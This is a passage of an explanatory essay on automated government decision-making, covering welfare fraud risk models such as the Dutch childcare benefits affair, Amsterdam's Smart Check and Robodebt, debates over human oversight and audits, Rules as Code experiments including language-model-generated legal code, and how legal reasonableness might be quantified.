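A caseworker who handles one benefit claim at a time can't see whether the software is picking out the right claims. The people who run the system can, and they can also change what the software predicts, what data it uses and what score triggers an investigation. They now have much of the discretion that caseworkers used to have.

### From street level to system level

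In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described welfare workers, police officers and similar public employees as "street-level bureaucrats". They deal directly with the public and have considerable discretion, and Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy. A law may promise support to people who can't find a job, but a welfare worker decides whether a particular applicant could have found one.

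*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers had changed officials' discretion in the Netherlands. In one example, student grants, officials once decided whether each student was gifted and poor enough, and how much to pay. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

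The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. The office had to standardise each step before automating it, so officials gradually lost their discretion. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still deal with the public but fill in fixed forms and follow decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles nearly every case, and the key people are system analysts and software designers.

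After automation, students no longer had to worry about an official's views on sewing. But if a designer defines parental income badly, the mistake affects every student whose parents fit the definition poorly, and the designer never meets any of them. Bovens and Zouridis thought that automation had almost perfected the application of the law, but they asked who would control the designers' discretion and how difficult cases would be treated fairly.

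Their account fits grants and traffic fines better than child protection. In Allegheny County, call screeners still made the decisions, although someone else had decided what the risk score would predict.

### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are irregular. Its software ranks the claims by risk, and its managers decide how many to investigate.

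| Claims flagged | Irregular claims found | Irregular claims missed | People investigated who did nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80 | 120 | 420 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 80 | 880 |

Flagging another 500 claims finds 40 more irregular ones but also means investigating 460 more people who did nothing wrong. That is between 11 and 12 innocent people for each extra irregular claim, compared with about five in the first 500. A manager who looks only at the overall figures would miss this difference.

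Whether the extra investigations are worthwhile depends on what they involve. If "irregular" includes a missing payslip and an investigation means a home visit while the claimant waits for money, 460 is a large number to accept. It may be acceptable if the agency is looking for organised fraud and the investigation is a quick check of its own records.

An investigator who receives one of the extra files can clear the claimant but can't decide that the agency should have stopped at 500. Even if investigators never made a mistake, 460 more innocent people would go through an investigation.

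The choice of data also affects everyone the system assesses. Rotterdam's fraud model ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. An investigator might clear a woman with poor Dutch, but the software would keep flagging others like her.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when managers make a harsh choice for everyone and caseworkers can't soften it. The state paid parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents had to pay the rest themselves. The tax authority ran the scheme and used a self-learning risk model to select applications for checks.

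Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a risk factor, so people without Dutch nationality received higher scores. Officials couldn't see what information had produced a score, which made it very hard to question. According to Amnesty International, the authority also had a bad incentive because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

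The model only selected people for scrutiny. The authority's reading of the law ruined many of them. Under the law, if the authority revised an allowance, the parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery". The authority took this to mean that parents who had failed to pay part of their own contribution, or couldn't prove they had paid it, must return the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and paid €1,800 of a €2,000 contribution could owe the full €10,000, when a proportionate reduction might have been €1,000.

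According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, the wording didn't force the authority to take this all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised the authority to reduce the allowance in such cases and assess each family individually, but it didn't change its approach. Parliament had also passed the law without a workable hardship clause. Caseworkers warned of the effects, but senior managers either never received the warnings or ignored them.

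Officials therefore no longer had the discretion to match a family's debt to its mistake. Someone at the authority had in effect made that decision once for all families. Some lower courts sided with parents, but the highest administrative court overruled them until October 2019, when it began to apply the principle of proportionality.

Between 2012 and 2019, the authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. The Venice Commission reports that 94% of these labels were unjustified. This figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons or tell the parents, so it isn't the model's error rate. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

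Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but the parents the model selected would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule. More careful reviewers could not have helped much unless they had the power to reduce a debt.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair system

Amsterdam's officials had these failures in mind when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. The software would replace the caseworker who decided which welfare applications to send for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

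The city took far more care than the tax authority had. The model used 15 factors, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Its design let staff see which factors had raised a score. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists several impact assessments and training on automation bias. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

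The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this target label was partly subjective, so the model could learn the investigators' habits along with the signs of a genuine error.

The developers also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

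| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests the opposite. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

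When two groups have different rates of error in their applications, an imperfect model generally can't be fair by every measure. Suppose 20 of 100 applications in one group contain errors and 40 of 100 in another. The model finds half the applications with errors in each group and wrongly flags ten people in each. The number of people wrongly flagged is equal, but half of the flagged people in the first group had no errors, compared with a third in the second.

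To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigating, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. They did the reverse for applications that hadn't needed investigating. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city hadn't checked.

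### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new version. The system led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Its bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off, a score of 0.56, was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but the change in bias is harder to explain.

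Some of the apparent bias may have been chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both equally. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, which would have shown whether the bias was real but would also have subjected more applicants to a possibly biased model.

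Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the results as positive on the chosen measures, but this is hard to reconcile with the figures the city gave Lighthouse Reports.

The three employees assigned to each flagged application could have protected some applicants from wrongful refusal. But none could have noticed from individual files that the software was wrongly flagging more women than men. The city found this by comparing results across groups.

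The Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, had objected to the project much earlier, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Its advice led the developers to drop age and other variables. In March 2022 the committee asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The committee had no veto, and the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

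Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own tests. The experiment had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk scores. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise staff discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

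Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the controversial cases, because an official usually makes the final decision in them. They also give agencies a reason to add a token reviewer. Green argues that discretion and meaningful involvement don't solve the problem either, because people misjudge the software's advice even with explanations and training.

Green attributes much of this to agencies adopting software because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

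Green's second objection is that human oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's COMPAS risk score as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that is never allowed to do so.

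Like Elish, Green warns that human oversight shifts blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the technology. Green adds that even perfect reviewers couldn't justify a tool that violates people's rights when it works correctly, and that such reviewers might make it harder to argue against using the tool.

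Green would replace reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a justification. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, transparent tests.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
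|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |

Where the table says "mainly or only people", the algorithm could play a part only if research showed it helped. The agency would also have to test the human oversight, first in experiments with volunteers and then with the staff who would do the work, and keep monitoring it after adoption. Without good evidence that the oversight worked, the agency would have to assume it didn't.

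The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its city council to do this for surveillance technology since 2018.

### How well the argument holds up

The evidence on human review is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Allegheny's screeners caught many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, but most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse when they overrode the algorithm. It therefore seems right to require agencies to prove that their reviewers help, though some agencies will be able to prove it.

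Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. The Dutch parents needed an official who could decide that a small mistake didn't justify a huge debt. Green's table allows for this by leaving people to make the decisions that need a lot of discretion. But a review of the risk model alone could have missed the repayment rule, which wasn't part of the software.

A harder objection is that Green's default leaves decisions with people without requiring anyone to justify their record. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a replacement for them. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why the city held AI to a higher standard than its staff. One answer is that software can repeat the same mistake across a whole city. Even so, agencies should have to publish the error rates of both the existing process and the new one, so the public can tell which is worse.

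Public approval may not protect unpopular groups either. In 2013, a criminal scheme to defraud the Dutch housing and healthcare benefit programmes came to light, and politicians and the public demanded tougher action. The childcare risk model might well have won a vote that year. The outright bans in Green's proposal, and courts willing to enforce people's rights, therefore matter more than the vote.

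Amsterdam also shows the limits of testing before adoption. The revised model passed its bias tests but failed with real applicants, so an agency would do better to approve a system for a limited trial and set a date to review that decision.

### Impact assessments and audits

An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system could harm and how the organisation will prevent that harm. Organisations normally do one before they start using the system. The Dutch tax authority didn't assess the risks to human rights before using its childcare model. Amsterdam did, but its assessments couldn't show how the model would behave with new applicants.

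Green found in 2022 that several laws required agencies to assess accuracy and fairness, but none required them to test beforehand how well staff and software worked together. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and lenders that use AI to assess creditworthiness, to consider the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.

An audit can compare a system's outcomes across groups. New York City has required such an audit for certain hiring software since July 2023. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law makes employers publish the results but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using software with a low one. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports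 from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

Privacy law can make outside audits difficult, because auditors need sensitive data about individuals. In Amsterdam, the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own data and sent back only the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The Venice Commission suggests that agencies keep anonymised training data so that others can check for bias later.

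An audit can also miss groups that nobody thought to compare, as happened with parents in Amsterdam. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model might treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women. Checking more combinations of characteristics helps only up to a point, because each group gets smaller and chance differences become more common.

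### Stopping a system

An audit protects people only if someone can act on its findings. Authorities have stopped several systems. Amsterdam itself ended Smart Check, and Rotterdam suspended its model after outside criticism. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* notes that people hailed this as the first case in the world to halt a digital welfare system on human rights grounds.

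The GDPR also lets regulators ban an organisation from processing personal data. Austria's data protection authority used this power in 2020 against the public employment service, which planned to use software that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. The service had praised the software as objective and precise, but responded to criticism by describing it as only a "second opinion" for its advisers.

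A federal court overturned the ban that December, partly because the advisers made the final decision. In 2023 a higher court set that ruling aside and sent the case back. Following the SCHUFA judgment, it held that the software's prediction could itself count as the automated decision if the advisers relied on it heavily enough.

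## Writing statutory rules as code

The Austrian employment service's software estimated each jobseeker's chances from data about other people. Software that checks whether someone qualifies for a benefit usually has a simpler task, because a statute already sets the conditions and programmers translate them into code. This translation involves more choices than it seems to. The "Rules as Code" movement wants governments to publish laws in a form that computers can run.

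### A benefit rule in code

Suppose a law contains two sections:

- Section 1: A person who earns less than $900 in a fortnight is entitled to a benefit of $600 for that fortnight.
- Section 2: Section 1 does not apply if the person refused suitable work during the fortnight.

A programmer splits the text into conditions, results and exceptions, and writes each one as code next to the provision it comes from.

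| Provision | Code |
|---|---|
| Section 1 | `if income < 900 then benefit = 600` |
| Section 2 (exception) | `if refused_work and work_suitable* then benefit = 0` |
| None | `otherwise benefit = 0` |

The asterisk marks the word that can't be coded as a condition. Software can compare an income with 900, but someone has to judge whether a warehouse job was suitable for a claimant with a bad back. The program can prompt a caseworker for that judgment and use the answer.

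The last line has no provision beside it, because neither section gives an amount for someone who earns $900 or more. The programmer assumed that the amount was zero. That is obviously correct in this case, but the layout lets a lawyer see that it is an assumption.

The programmer then runs the program on cases that lawyers have already worked out by hand.

| Test case | Correct benefit |
|---|---|
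| Earned $500, refused no work | $600 |
| Earned exactly $900 | $0 |
| Earned $500, refused work that a caseworker found suitable | $0 |
| Earned $500, refused work that nobody has assessed | Unclear |

Testing can also show that an ordinary word is ambiguous. If a claimant works in one fortnight and gets paid in the next, the programmer has to decide whether she "earns" the money when she does the work or when she is paid.

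### The British Nationality Act

In the summer of 1983, researchers in London translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that they chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and so new that no court rulings complicated it. Under one rule, roughly, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the UK after the Act took effect and had a parent who was a citizen or settled there at the time. The program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions and prompts the user for any missing facts.

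The researchers repeatedly had to rewrite earlier rules when they reached later sections of the Act. They had treated parenthood as permanent, for example, but under the Act a man could become a child's legal father by marrying the mother after the birth. They had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent.

The Act also contains vague phrases such as "good character". The researchers left these undefined and let the program give qualified answers like "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

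The Act's rule on abandoned babies caused more trouble. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false, which usually suits exceptions, because a general rule should hold until someone shows that an exception applies. But if a baby's parents are unknown, a simple program can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it treats the contrary as shown and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's intended result. The researchers solved this by having the program grant citizenship if either parent was unknown, and ask the user about the parents only if both had been identified.

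They also noticed that the parents might turn up later and prove to be foreigners who had never settled in the UK. The program would then have to withdraw the baby's citizenship, and the Act did not provide for this.

The unassessed job in the benefit example raises a similar question. The claimant gets $600 if the program assumes the job is unsuitable until a caseworker finds otherwise, but nothing if it assumes the job is suitable until she proves otherwise.

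### Exceptions in Catala

Logicians call this kind of reasoning default logic. A conclusion holds unless something shows that an exception applies, and new information can reverse it. Catala, a programming language that French researchers designed for legislation, uses default logic as its foundation. Its basic expression has the form ⟨exceptions | condition :- result⟩, so the benefit rule becomes:

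`⟨ ⟨ | refused suitable work :- 0 ⟩ | income < 900 :- 600 ⟩`

The computer checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it uses that exception's result. If none applies, it checks the general condition. If two apply, it stops and reports a conflict.

Suppose a later amendment gives carers $700 whatever they earn. A carer who refuses suitable work now falls under two exceptions. An ordinary program might apply whichever exception the programmer put first, without warning. Catala reports an error, so the team knows that a lawyer has to decide which exception takes priority.

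In a Catala program, the code for a provision sits next to the wording of that provision, which helps a lawyer spot any mismatch (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). A lawyer and a programmer normally write the code together (*Machina Pauliana*, 2026). When researchers used Catala for French family benefits, they found an error in an existing program. *Closing the Loop* (2026) places the error in the benefits agency's own software, but Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, places it in OpenFisca, a separate model of taxes and benefits.

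### Different programmers, different programs

Even when a rule is clear, competent people can translate it into programs that give different answers. In 2013 Lisa Shay and colleagues tested this with speed limits. The Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that speeding looks like an ideal case for automation, because drivers are liable whatever their reason for speeding. The researchers recorded a car's speed during a commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue tickets for it. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

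The programmers had to settle questions that a speed limit leaves open. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the car spends 30 seconds at two miles an hour over the limit. A program that counts readings issues 30 tickets, one that counts continuous stretches of speeding issues one, and one that allows a small margin for error issues none. Results still varied among programmers given a lawyer-reviewed specification, but less.

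A police officer would probably ignore those 30 seconds. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), some of them from the same team, argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that governments should preserve some of this inefficiency as a safeguard against perfect enforcement. But officers don't always overlook minor offences evenhandedly, so a published tolerance of a few miles an hour might be fairer.

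Legal training doesn't remove the differences. In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) had three legally trained research assistants code sections of Australia's Copyright Act. They worked alone in the first week, and in the second they spent two hours agreeing on key terms before coding different sections separately. A follow-up, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), compared two groups of four participants in Bangladesh, first with training and monitoring and then working independently. The table shows how many of the coded rules matched.

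| Comparison | Working independently | With help |
|---|---|---|
| QUT, as written | 0% | 1% |
| QUT, after tidying up the code | 17% | 39% |
| Follow-up, as written | 18% | 87% |
| Follow-up, after matching rules by meaning | 38% | 97% |

These figures may overstate the disagreement, because they compare the code rather than the decisions it would produce. One QUT coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, while another split it into eight, including teaching and lecturing. The two versions might well give the same answer in most cases. Neither experiment ran the programs on a common set of cases, which would have been a better test. The samples were also tiny, and in both experiments the two stages used different sections of the Act.

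But some of the differences were real disagreements about the law. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a second QUT project, in which three legally trained coders worked on an Act requiring financial firms to say whom their products are for. A literal reading often didn't settle what the code should be, so the team also had to consider the Act's purpose and the regulator's guidance. The paper cites an earlier analysis that found 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision.

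The 97% agreement in the follow-up is encouraging for a government that wants several teams to code one statute consistently, but teams with the same training can make the same mistake. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that only a court can give an authoritative reading, and only for provisions that someone has disputed, so most of a statute has no authoritative reading to check the code against.

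### Language models as coders

Language models can now draft such programs in seconds. Researchers at Georgetown University tested them on the rules for SNAP and Medicaid, the American food and health programmes for people on low incomes, and published the results in March 2025. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that models produced better code when the policy was simple and the instructions were detailed. Chatbots asked directly about eligibility were often wrong but sounded confident. The researchers concluded that people had to review the output.

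Code can run and still be wrong. *Closing the Loop* cites a test in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid, but valid syntax doesn't show that the code applies the law correctly. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) instead checked answers to tax cases. OpenAI's o3 did best when it translated both the facts and some of the statute into a logic program, while smaller models solved only a handful of cases that way.

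*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) tested generated code against official code. The Dutch government publishes the decision tables behind a website where people check whether they need an environmental permit. One table determines whether someone must notify the authorities before putting up a wind turbine, based on its rotor size, its location and whether it belongs to a wind farm. Graus asked GPT-5.1 to write 95 of these tables from the legal text. On average, the generated tables gave the same answer as the official ones in only 51% to 53% of test scenarios. Some looked much like the official tables but gave different answers, and others looked different but gave the same answers, which is another reason not to rely on comparisons of code alone.

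Graus had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better. Testing a better model still requires reliable answers to check it against, and Bae shows how hard these are to find. Researchers usually grade a legal program against answers from someone who has read the same law, so a program that misreads the law in the same way is marked correct. Bae instead used 10,901 annual statements in which listed Korean companies reported whether they legally counted as small or medium-sized.

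Bae's hand-written program initially agreed with 83% to 86% of the statements. Agreement rose to about 90% after Bae added a transitional provision that let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. The provision isn't in the main text of the statute, so a programmer who coded only the current rules would miss it. Benefit laws often protect existing claimants in the same way when the rules change.

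Four language models also wrote versions of the rule. Giving them the right provisions seemed to help less when Bae graded the results against the companies' statements than when Bae graded them against Bae's own reading. The companies may have made mistakes too, so their statements show how people applied the law, which isn't always what it requires.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a wrong line of code can do. The welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits every fortnight based on income in that fortnight, while the tax office held annual income figures from employers. After a pilot in 2015, the government introduced an online system in 2016 that compared the two agencies' income records to find people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. If a claimant didn't supply better information, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights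 it covered.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing in the next 13. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work. The table applies section 1 of the imaginary law above.

| Period | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit due on real income | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
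| 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $1,000 | $600 | $0 |

She earned $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. She correctly received 13 payments of $600, but the system treated her as having earned too much in each of those fortnights and demanded $7,800 back. Real Australian benefits fell gradually as income rose, so the sums differed, but the error was the same. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and many people on unemployment benefits have irregular ones.

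Averaging was not entirely new, but staff had previously examined the discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. The new system could send that many letters in a week because it left the investigation to claimants, who had to explain the discrepancy online, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In the terms of the nationality program, the designers had chosen the wrong default by having the system treat missing evidence as proof of a debt.

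Averaging was also unlawful, because an annual figure can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Tribunal members ruled this in individual cases from 2017, but the department didn't appeal, the tribunal didn't publish the rulings, and the averaging continued for everyone else. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

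A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before Robodebt began, that its method of calculating debts might not be consistent with the law. Witt and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe Robodebt as a case of legal errors "inadvertently encoded in the system". In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and recommended that the government make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine.

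Writing the code beside the statute would have shown such an expert that no provision corresponded to the line that averaged the income. Testing against the department's own records would not have exposed this, because a program that averaged incomes would have matched the department's decisions from those years very well.

The government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. A class action settlement in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

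### Laws against automating discretion

Some countries limit which legal rules an authority can leave to software. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure statute has barred full automation where an authority has discretion or a margin of judgement. An authority has a margin of judgement when the courts accept its own assessment of whether a legal term applies, as they often do with exam grades.

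This exclusion is narrower than it seems. German courts normally decide for themselves what a vague word such as "suitable" means and treat it as having one right answer, so the word doesn't automatically give the authority a margin of judgement. Section 35a also doesn't govern most welfare benefits, which fall under a separate provision in the Social Code. That provision allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the case, much like the rule for tax returns. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would otherwise miss.

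Finland took a different approach in rules that came into force in May 2023. An authority can automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. In the benefit example, a caseworker could decide whether the work was suitable and leave the rest to the software. The software must follow rules that people have written in advance based on the law, which excludes systems that learn their rules from data. Claimants must generally be able to ask the authority to reconsider the decision free of charge.

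A ban on automating discretion would not have stopped Robodebt, because whether someone earned $2,000 or nothing in a fortnight is a question of fact, and the repayment was arithmetic. Finland's requirement that the rules follow the law would have prohibited the averaging, but it would have stopped the scheme only if someone had checked the rules and had the power to intervene.

### Interpretation before the first case

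Critics of Rules as Code object that programming a law means interpreting it. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, argues that whoever applies a legal rule has to interpret it in light of the circumstances. A programmer does much of this interpretation before the first claim arrives. If the programmer decides that people "earn" money on the day they receive it, that settles the question for every claimant. A claimant sees only the amount and may never learn that there was another reading. Bae notes that researchers who coded French housing benefits in Catala found many such "micro-choices".

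One reply is to code only the rules that are suitable for it. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes formalising law that can and should be executable, such as tax rules, and leaving out constitutional interpretation. It acknowledges that words like "reasonable" are vague on purpose. This is sensible but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the speed limit also looked suitable.

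Other supporters have a more modest aim. *Jersey's project on parsing drafts for if-then structures for "Rules as Code"* (Waddington, 2023) describes how the island's legislative drafters mark the logical structure of a bill as they write it. Computers can then use the structure, but no program has to decide anyone's case. If the drafters notice at this stage that "earns" is ambiguous, they can change the bill, and the legislature settles the question instead of a programmer. The nationality program's developers saw the same possibility when they showed it to Home Office officials in 1984.

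Supporters can also point out that caseworkers interpret the law out of public view. Two of them may read "earns" differently without either recording why. If the rule is published as code, anyone who can read it can find the line that interprets the word and challenge it. This is an advantage, but most claimants can't read code and would need a lawyer or an advice organisation to do it for them. New Zealand and Denmark both began programmes in 2018, but *Law at the Speed of AI* describes most government work so far as pilots.

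In *Responsible automatically processable regulation*, Guitton, Mayer and colleagues (2024) suggest keeping disputed interpretations visible. Their example is a traffic rule that lets drivers overtake only if there is "a suitable gap". Several people with different backgrounds would first mark the vague terms and separately write down their interpretations. If they couldn't agree, the software would include each interpretation and show where the results differed. A benefits agency could calculate a claim once using the date of the work and once using the date of the payment. If both calculations gave $600, the software could pay it, but if the amounts differed, a caseworker would decide.

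## Reasonableness in software and data

An agency can calculate a claim under each meaning of "earns" because there are only two, but "reasonable" has no short list of meanings. To automate it, programmers have to replace it with something measurable, such as a comparison of costs, a frequency in past records or a prediction of what people would decide. How well any of these works depends partly on the word's role in the law concerned.

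### What "reasonable" does

In negligence law, someone who causes harm is liable if a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken more care. Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the reasonable person isn't the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. Doing one's best isn't enough either. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the court rejected his argument that he had used his best judgement.

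Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), American police may briefly stop someone if specific facts would lead a reasonable person to suspect a crime. This "reasonable suspicion" standard requires more than a hunch but less than the "probable cause" needed for an arrest.

Under the *Wednesbury* standard in British judicial review, named after a 1947 case, a court overturns an official's decision as unreasonable only if no reasonable authority could have made it. The decision doesn't have to be the best one. Two officials can therefore reach opposite decisions that are both reasonable, so software that looks for the one reasonable answer would be solving the wrong problem.

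### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to calculate reasonable care comes from a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

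*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a supermarket could pay someone £15,000 a year to check its floors every half hour, which would lower the chance of a serious fall from 10% to 4%. The relevant probability is the six-percentage-point reduction, because some falls would happen even with the checks. A fall would cost £40,000 in medical treatment, £160,000 in lost earnings if the victim has a job, and £100,000 for pain.

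| Likely victim and what counts as loss | *L* | *P* × *L* | Are the checks required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker: treatment, earnings and pain | £300,000 | £18,000 | Yes |
| Worker: treatment and earnings only | £200,000 | £12,000 | No |
| Retired person: treatment and pain | £140,000 | £8,400 | No |

The shop can look up the cost of the checks and estimate the probability from accident records, although someone has to decide whether to use this shop's records or those of every shop in the chain. None of these records contains a monetary value for pain. The last row is more troubling because it implies that a supermarket beside a retirement home is allowed to take less care than one beside an office block. A court could avoid this by valuing every victim's injury equally, but that is a moral decision about the formula that can't be derived from the formula itself.

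The calculation also treats a pound saved by the shop as equal to a pound of harm to a customer. Many people would object to this because the shop keeps the savings while it is the customer who suffers the broken hip.

Ordinary people don't seem to use the formula. In four experiments by Jaeger (2021), participants' judgments of whether someone behaved reasonably consistently depended on what other people did, and never on whether the precaution was worth its cost.

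### The chance of finding a weapon

Reasonable suspicion looks easier to measure, because a search soon shows whether the officer was right. In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied stops in New York in which officers suspected someone of illegally possessing a weapon. Officers filled in a form after each stop, and the researchers used only the details an officer could have known beforehand, such as the time and place, the person's age, sex, race and build, and reasons such as "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements". They added how often officers had found weapons in nearby stops in the previous year.

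They then fitted a logistic regression to about 300,000 stops from 2009 and 2010. This type of model weights each factor and converts the total into a probability. They used it to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of about 288,000 stops from 2011 and 2012. The estimates were well calibrated, so where the model gave a 5% chance, officers found a weapon about 5% of the time.

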